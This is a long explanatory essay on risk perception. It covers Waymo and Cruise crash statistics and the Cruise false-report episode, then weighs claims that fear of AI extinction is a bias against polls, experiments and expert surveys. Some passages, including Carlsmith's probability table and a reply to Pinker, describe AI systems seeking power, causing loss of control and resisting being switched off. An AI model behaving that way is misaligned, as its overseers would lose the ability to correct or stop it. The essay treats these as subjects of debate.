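Waymo has driven enough miles to meet every standard for injuries in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but none of the standards for deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report fatal crashes as a separate category.

The 275-million-mile figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles.

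In the IIHS study, human drivers on city streets were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about one over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes over that distance that killed or seriously injured anyone, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports that the company has not yet obtained add to the number. That suggests a rate no more than half the human one. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so chance could still explain the difference.

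Indirect evidence makes it less likely that Waymo's record is due to chance. A car that rarely has serious crashes will probably have few fatal ones, and Waymo's cars don't drink or speed. The company has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have driven in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation by the manufacturer is weaker evidence than miles on the road. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the record doesn't yet prove it.

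### Cruise

None of this applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other operator of driverless cars published enough information about its mileage. American law does not require operators to do so.

In the spring of 2023, Cruise calculated that its cars had had 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. A human driver would probably have got out to look.

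Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. Lawyers the company later hired found that its staff had tried to play the officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and separately admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

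The accident has little statistical weight. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, and human drivers injure about four people over that distance, based on the national rate of reported injuries. The false report matters more, because nearly every comparison between driverless cars and human drivers, including the IIHS study, depends on companies' own accounts of their crashes.

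Teoh and colleagues found that over five million miles, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police. That is about eight per million miles. Most happened in San Francisco, where the study's rates were 2.4 per million miles for human drivers and 1.6 for Waymo. The comparison is rough because Cruise drove in some of the busiest parts of the city, and the company had measured itself against a different group of drivers. Still, the two companies had cars on the same streets under much the same rules, and Cruise may have crashed five times as often as Waymo. Someone who distrusted self-driving cars in general in the summer of 2023 seems to have been right about Cruise, whose advertisements were calling humans terrible drivers, but was wrong about Waymo.

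Waymo's record is even less relevant to driver-assistance systems. In 2024 the federal road safety agency linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. Tesla is now also testing driverless cars (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Their safety will depend on Tesla's software and sensors, so Waymo's mileage, however large, can't establish it.

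### Closed lanes

Waymo's own comparison covers only city streets, because the company has not driven enough freeway miles to measure a crash rate there.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones after the company took corrective steps. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and no car had hit anything. It then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, in parts of Arizona, Florida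 and Texas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second halt of the year.

The ban came after a clip of the Waymo and the highway patrol had spread widely online, but the service's excellent record doesn't show that officials overreacted, because that record comes from different roads. On a freeway, cars pass work crews at much higher speeds. The incidents that led to the ban injured nobody, but that is weak evidence of safety for the same reason that Google's 1.3 million miles were.

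The incidents also show that the cars' errors can come in clusters, which a crash rate doesn't reveal. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as the three on Highway 101 did. The shared software also has an advantage, because one good correction repairs every car in the fleet. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo fixes the problem. In the meantime, its cars can keep carrying passengers on the city streets where it has shown that they are safer than human drivers.

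## Artificial intelligence: who says the worry is a bias, and on what grounds

The largest worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that companies will build systems more capable than people, fail to make them do what people want, and lose control of them, perhaps killing everyone. Waymo could answer its critics by counting crashes, but no count can yet settle this worry. Critics of the worry have therefore spent much of their effort explaining why people hold it, blaming biases of judgement, a panic that greets every new technology, sloppy reasoning, and the self-interest of those who give the warnings.

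### Biases of judgement

Much of the vocabulary comes from Adam Thierer, who in 2013 worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University that has taken large donations from the Koch family's foundations. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He was writing about online predators, privacy and hacking, not AI. He attributed technopanics partly to psychology, arguing that people compare risks badly and give more weight to bad news than to good ("negativity bias"). He quoted the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker on how a memorable plane crash looms larger than more frequent car crashes, an example of the availability heuristic, though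 the passage doesn't name it. He also blamed nostalgia, parents' fears for their children, and campaigners and companies that profit from alarm.

Thierer's definition doesn't require the response to be mistaken. That requirement comes from a second term, "threat inflation", which he took from scholars of foreign policy. They use it for attempts by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify", so a critic who alleges threat inflation needs such an analysis. Thierer had something like it for the merger of AOL and Time Warner in 2000. Columnists had warned of "new totalitarianisms", and within three years the company had reported losses of $99 billion. He had less evidence on hacking, where he treated predictions of a catastrophic attack as an appeal to fear. In 2017 a single piece of malware, NotPetya, fell far short of the "digital Pearl Harbor" that some had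 predicted, but it did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate.

Ten years later the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative Washington think tank funded by donations from individuals, foundations and companies, applied one of these biases to AI. AEI's *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces fear of AI to evolution, on the grounds that anxious ancestors noticed predators and survived, so people now look for threats whether or not they exist.

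That account can't explain why worry about AI grew when it did, because people were presumably just as prone to negativity bias in 2010. It may not even describe an error. If ignoring a lion is a thousand times as bad as running from a rustle in the grass, it makes sense to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. Someone who follows that rule will be right to run even though there will almost never be a lion. The AEI post is milder than its title. It acknowledges that worry helps people plan, calls AI a mixed bag, and is mostly about jobs.

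Pinker has made the charge of bias most directly. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that any probability given to a very unlikely event in a complex system reflects only the assessor's subjective confidence. Such estimates, he wrote, "tend to be inflated by the Availability and Negativity biases", and by a public that sees prophets of doom as serious people. He compared the fear of extinction by AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, a fault in how old programs stored dates that led people to predict that planes would fall and reactors would fail on 1 January 2000.

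He had evidence that the fear of Y2K was exaggerated, because many countries and small businesses made no preparations and came to no harm. He had no such evidence about AI, only the diagnosis of bias. Like Sunstein on the coronavirus, he said that nobody could reliably quantify the threat and still called other people's fear of it exaggerated.

Unlike Pinker, who is an academic, executives and investors who dismiss the worry seldom use psychologists' terms. The two most prominent, Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, seem not to have mentioned "availability bias" or "probability neglect" in their best-known attacks on the worry. They talk instead about panic, bad science and hidden motives. This is a little surprising in Andreessen's case, because he has highly praised the idea of availability cascades.

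### The panic that always passes

Andreessen (2023), whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, which he called a "social contagion". He conceded that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about, but held that panics inflate legitimate concerns into hysteria.

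A month earlier the Center for Data Innovation had published a fuller version of the argument. The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose supporters have included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, described a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages:

1. Trusting Beginnings, when few people know the technology and "alarmists" start to warn about it.
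2. Rising Panic, when journalists and politicians repeat the warnings and the wildest claims crowd out the rest.
3. Deflating Fears, when the public uses the technology and sees that the warnings were exaggerated.
4. Moving On, when the alarmists find something else to fear.

Grady and Castro cite printed books, recorded sound and film as precedents. Newspapers in the 1880s blamed cheap novels for suicides, and a German physician blamed jazz for tooth decay in 1927. Grady and Castro placed AI that generates text and images in the second stage, and advised politicians to hold off on new rules for it until the hysteria had passed.

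These precedents show that people can be very wrong about what a new medium will do to the young, but the list contains only technologies that turned out well. In his published notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, why the archive of old panics that Andreessen recommended left those people out. One such person was the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The industry dismissed the danger, and the United States did not ban the fuel from ordinary cars until 1996.

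Some of the fears on the list were also more justified than Grady and Castro say. They call the musicians' fear of losing work to recordings unfounded, but films with recorded sound put thousands of cinema musicians out of work in the few years after 1927.

Even a fair list of false alarms would not rule out a real one, just as the five outbreaks before COVID-19 did not rule out a pandemic. If each feared technology had a 14% chance of causing disaster, 20 in a row would still prove harmless about one time in 20. The argument from past panics also assumes that AI belongs with novels and gramophones, while the people worried about AI compare it to nuclear weapons. And no list of past panics could include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

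Another problem with the advice to wait is that true and false alarms look the same in the first two stages. In both, specialists give warnings, journalists exaggerate them and politicians repeat them. The alarms differ only in what happens next. Waiting to find out is sensible if the harm would be gradual and reversible, as with bad novels, but people worried about extinction think it would be neither.

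Thierer returned to the subject with two co-authors in May 2024. He was by then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and one of his co-authors worked for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for new technology. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) are more careful than their title, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, suggests. They say that the label "technopanic" "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless" and that many critics of AI have been levelheaded. They object to a style of argument marked by quasi-religious talk of end times, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping government control, and failure to mention the drawbacks of that control.

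Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to enforce an international ban on large AI systems by bombing data centres that broke it, even at some risk of nuclear war. People can reject that policy however likely they think an AI catastrophe is, just as they can reject a long drive for petrol during a sniper attack. So the fourth sign, silence about costs, is a good test of a proposal. Talk of end times and killer robots only shows how someone writes, and even an accurate warning of extinction would have to mention something like the end of the world.

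Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also complain that talk of extinction pushes smaller dangers aside. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar argument in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (September 2026), writing that people who blindly believe such warnings will miss real risks, including economic upheaval. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people. They reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, so they can't show whether talk of extinction leaves politicians less time for smaller problems.

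### One dubious assumption after another

Pinker made a different criticism in 2023, in a dialogue with the political writer Richard Hanania. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reproduces the passage, and the blogger says his own view is close to it. Pinker wrote that people worried about extinction start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", until their reasoning is no longer grounded in experience. He said that each step multiplies their ignorance.

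This argument is about the case for worry, not just the people who make it. Its arithmetic is right, because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as they did in Rasmussen's event trees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith openly multiplied such probabilities in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's probability |
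|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that reliably do what people want are much harder to build than ones that only seem good enough to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
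| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who gave each of the six steps a probability of 30% would get less than 1 in 1,000. So Pinker is right that a chain of guesses should make people less sure of its conclusion. But whether the final probability is negligible depends on the guesses, and 5% is high for a catastrophe of that size.

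An estimate based on a single chain of events also understates a danger that can arise in several ways. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, cites experiments in which people overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%.

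He points out that a reassurance can also depend on a chain of claims. If a technology is safe only when five separate safeguards all work, the argument for its safety can fail at any of the five. Pinker's essay on doomsday has some reassurances of this kind. It argues that a designed intelligence need not want to dominate anyone, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not be so foolish as to hand it control without testing it. These are claims about AI, so they are more useful than a diagnosis of bias. The usual reply to the first is that a system doesn't need to want power for its own sake, since having more resources and not being switched off would help it with almost any goal. The second is a prediction about how careful companies will be, and the incidents of 2026 have made it harder to rely on.

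### Who profits

Andreessen borrowed his account of motives from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in the 1980s that Baptists and bootleggers had both gained from bans on selling alcohol. In AI, Andreessen wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out smaller competitors. He also counted many researchers as bootleggers because universities and foundations pay them, writing that people who study AI safety for a living "are paid to be doomers".

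Jacobs followed the link Andreessen gave to support his claim that universities pay people to attack AI. He wrote that it led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

The newsletter Disconnect turned the argument on Andreessen, noting that his essay would help raise the value of AI companies. His firm had led a $150 million investment in one of them, Character.AI, three months before he published the essay. The other side has money too, some of it from the same industry. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

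Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. He answered that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still plays to win. What matters is whether a system behaves as if it had goals, which people can test. Andreessen also asked what evidence would prove the worried wrong. That is a reasonable question, though he could also have said what evidence would change his own mind.

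Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has gone further than Andreessen. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use and has become the most valuable company in the world, so a slowdown in AI would probably cost it a great deal. Huang's remarks grew sharper over 2026. In May he said that some chief executives who warn of apocalypse have a "God complex" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". In September he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end by 2030, and said he didn't know the motives of the AI leaders who predict catastrophe (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

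He called concerns about safety legitimate, and said companies should put more engineers to work on it and go as fast as they can "but not faster than we should".

Two days after Hong's article, the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI. Hinton puts the chance that AI leads to societal collapse at 10 to 20%. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that the record of people who predict doom was "literally horrible". Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, notes that Hinton agrees the figure is not grounded on science, because he told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess".

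Huang's 0% is also an estimate, and he gave no more scientific support for it than Hinton gave for 10%. No evidence could change it, because evidence multiplies the odds by some ratio, and zero times any ratio is zero. People who feel that certain are often wrong. In a 1977 experiment by the Oregon psychologists, which Yudkowsky describes, people who gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right about common causes of death were right only 90% of the time. Huang may have meant only that the end of the world by 2030 is very unlikely, which many worried people would accept.

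His case is stronger on the record of earlier forecasts, though those forecasts were more about when AI would arrive than whether it would be dangerous. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2006 that he had once given a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and that the estimate now looked to him like "complete gibberish".

### Makers who share the worry

Electricity companies, seed companies, Purdue and carmakers all told the public that its fears were exaggerated, but AI companies disagree with one another. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide, to give work on preventing harm time to catch up, and for independent auditors to check companies' safety standards. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI,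 Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on the need to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents, programs that act on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months.

A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports this alongside President Trump's remark blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. On 15 September Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), quoting the *Guardian*).

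This division makes some diagnoses of bias harder to defend. Grady and Castro expected panic to fade as people became familiar with a technology, but some of the people who build AI, who are among the most familiar with it, are worried about it.

Critics answer that warnings of danger help sell the product. Someone who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, and Andreessen suggested in 2023 that some AI builders confess guilt to claim credit. Huang has suggested that some of the talk of danger is meant to win cybersecurity business. Thierer made the general point in 2013, citing firms that stoked fears about children online and then sold age-verification tools. An agreed slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead.

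The suspicion is reasonable and fits the companies' conduct, since all of them kept building. But a company might also keep building because it believes the danger is real and expects less careful rivals to continue without it. A slowdown would also cost Anthropic and OpenAI revenue, so someone interested only in sales would not ask for one. If Amodei would have given his warning whether or not he believed it, the public can learn nothing from it, and the same holds for Huang's reassurance. The charge of self-interest fits Coxon and Hinton badly, because Coxon gave up his job and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

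### The same diagnosis in reverse

People who worry about AI have their own list of biases that they attribute to people who don't, and Yudkowsky drew up much of it. He argued that the availability heuristic leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction, because nobody can remember an extinction. Pinker used the same heuristic to argue the opposite, that people think such scenarios likely because they are easy to imagine. Neither measured which effect is larger.

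Yudkowsky also blamed the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to leave action to others. In the best-known experiment, smoke seeped into a room where volunteers were waiting. 75% of those who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. He suggested that people may likewise think a real danger would already have alarmed everyone else.

The evidence for this list is no firmer than the evidence for its rival. Yudkowsky relied on the Oregon finding that newspaper coverage distorts people's estimates of deaths, which later studies mostly failed to replicate. The bystander effect looks weaker outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched security-camera recordings of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in in nine out of ten. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, seems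 to have had this problem in mind when he wrote *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* (2024), a passage cut from an earlier draft on AI safety. He chose biases whose experiments other researchers had replicated. That makes his list more reliable as psychology, but it doesn't show that a particular person who is calm about AI is wrong.

Some of the sharpest claims that people who worry about AI are biased come from people close to them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that he distrusted very high estimates of the chance of doom, partly because of how people find and pass on arguments. If a community spends more effort looking for reasons to fear AI than for reasons not to, its members will meet more good arguments for fear, whether or not the fear is justified. He still thought the risk was important. The same argument could apply to optimism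 at a company whose staff spend their days on what AI can do for customers.

A determined critic can therefore find a bias in anyone, blaming fear of AI on watching too many films and lack of fear on never having seen an extinction. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem and advised his readers to show first that an opponent has the facts wrong, asking, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" His example was a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. A reviewer might fairly call it overwrought, but it takes astronomy to find out how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Astronomers have since found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those will hit the planet in the next century.

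## Artificial intelligence: how the bias claim fares against the evidence

Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has a comparable count of disasters caused by AI. The claim that people worry about AI because of a bias is easier to check than the risk itself, because it implies predictions about people.

If the availability heuristic drives the worry, people should most fear the disasters that films have made easy to picture, such as machines turning on their makers, and their fear should jump when such a story appears in the news. If probability neglect drives it, they should care intensely about extinction whatever odds they give it. If ignorance drives it, specialists should be much calmer than the public, as scientists were about genetically modified food.

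### What Americans tell pollsters

Many Americans are worried about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
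| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | The same, but with stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, late September | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
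| Economist/YouGov, early October | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do in polls about a week apart. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. Some of the gap may come from method, since Quinnipiac telephones people and YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, uses an online panel. But one poll's mention of a safety check probably accounts for much of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. These people are asking for the independent estimate of risk that a debiasing argument needs, so it would be odd to treat their answer as a symptom of bias.

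The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruit people at random. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37% chose it. But in all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's, mostly concerned people outnumbered mostly excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

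People can be negative about AI without fearing extinction, and the wording of questions about extinction changes the result even more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when YouGov (2026) asked around the start of June whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses another poll taken that week, in which 27% of registered voters called extinction by AI likely.

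So perhaps half of Americans are concerned about an extinction they don't think is likely. That could be probability neglect, but someone who puts the chance at 2% can also be "somewhat concerned" without making an error. To show neglect, a pollster would have to find that people who think extinction very unlikely are about as concerned as people who think it likely, and none of these polls reports that.

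The priorities voters gave in Jain's poll don't fit the panic that critics describe. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought human extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Either they don't quite mean it when they tell a pollster that humanity will probably die out, or they mean it and hardly react.

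Campaigners also use biases to explain why warnings about extinction from AI fail to move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and advise talking about jobs and mental health instead of extinction.

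### Which harms people fear

Between November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic (2026) about 20 possible harms from AI. Job loss worried 64% of them, becoming unable to think without AI 56%, and misinformation 52%. For each of the other 17 harms, most people said they were not worried. Respondents chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the answers, but other surveys had similar results. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.), a smaller study, put misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top of 16 worries. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Americans now fear what AI might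 do to politics or the economy more than they fear climate change.

If films were driving the worry, rogue machines should be near the top of these lists. Availability may still be at work, though, if people worry most about what they have already seen happen. Anthropic points out that each of the leading fears has a precedent in an older technology: factory automation cost people jobs, smartphones made people dependent and social media spread falsehoods.

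An experiment with made-up chatbot failures suggests the same. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes how 960 Americans responded to short scenarios. Most knew about failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they often didn't know about problems that arise earlier, such as how developers collect their data. This fits the availability heuristic, which would lead people to underrate any danger that has not shown itself yet.

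The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and preregistered their hypotheses. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

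Participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, and thought AI less capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm, if they happened, about equally. That is strange if one of the harms is the end of humanity, but it is the opposite of giving too much weight to the size of the worst case.

Reading five catastrophe headlines in a row raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. So vivid stories can increase this worry, as the availability heuristic implies, but the increase was small, and people gave their ratings immediately after reading.

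The headlines did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

The distraction theory is still popular. In November 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick told Axios that the focus on existential risk "is stealing all the attention" (Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He may be right about companies and conferences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that experiments on individuals do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time. But among the public, job loss seems to be getting more attention than existential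 risk.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from the audience and the physicist Greg Kestin, who also raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports people's estimates of the risk before and after the event.

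They asked the audience, before and after, how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Only 89 of about 180 people answered both surveys, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question, which did not assume that companies proceed unimpeded.

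The rise is also smaller than it sounds. People picked from seven ranges, and the median moved from the midpoint of one range (40–60%) to the midpoint of the next (60–80%). The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers accounted for most of the change in estimates. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. People who hear a good argument for the first time should change their estimates more than people who already know it, so this pattern is consistent with learning. But a persuasive talk could produce the same pattern even if its argument were bad, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. To distinguish learning from persuasion, someone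 would have to test whether an hour-long talk by Pinker lowered a similar audience's estimates by as much.

If an hour of argument can move a newcomer's estimate of 50% by 12 points, the estimate is poor evidence that AI is dangerous. It is equally poor evidence of a fixed irrational fear, which an hour of argument should not change.

### Whether specialists are calmer

Critics who call worry about AI a bias can't point to a large majority of scientists who think the technology safe, as critics could in disputes over genetically modified food.

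*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.5%) and for cyberattacks and weapons (21%). With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to 12%.

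In this study, "catastrophe" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, so an event far short of extinction can count. The sample also overrepresents people who worry about AI, because many of the specialists work on AI risk, a field that people who think AI harmless seldom enter, and some nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that such experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a proven forecasting record.

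Their ranking is still useful, because a tendency to worry too much about everything wouldn't by itself change the order. Judged against that ranking, the public seems to worry too much about dependence on AI and too little about weapons and dangerous capabilities. Dependence was the second most common fear in Anthropic's survey, but the specialists ranked the closest item on their list, overreliance and unsafe use, 20th of 24 for severity. The two groups agree more on misinformation, which the specialists ranked in the top five for severity, and on work. Inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that the specialists still put above 10% even with precautions.

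The specialists may have some availability bias too. When they were asked to name the three risks that concerned them most, including ones outside their field, overreliance ranked eighth among their answers. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have been more salient to people who didn't study them.

A broader group of AI experts is more divided. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from safety research, such as the reasons an AI might resist being switched off. This makes it harder to attribute the worry to ignorance, but it doesn't show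 that knowledge causes worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

People who are more familiar with AI do tend to worry less about it. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, against 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. But Anthropic acknowledges that heavy users tend to be enthusiasts for new technology to begin with, and they were about as likely as Americans overall to support government involvement (74% against 71%).

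### The forecasters' record

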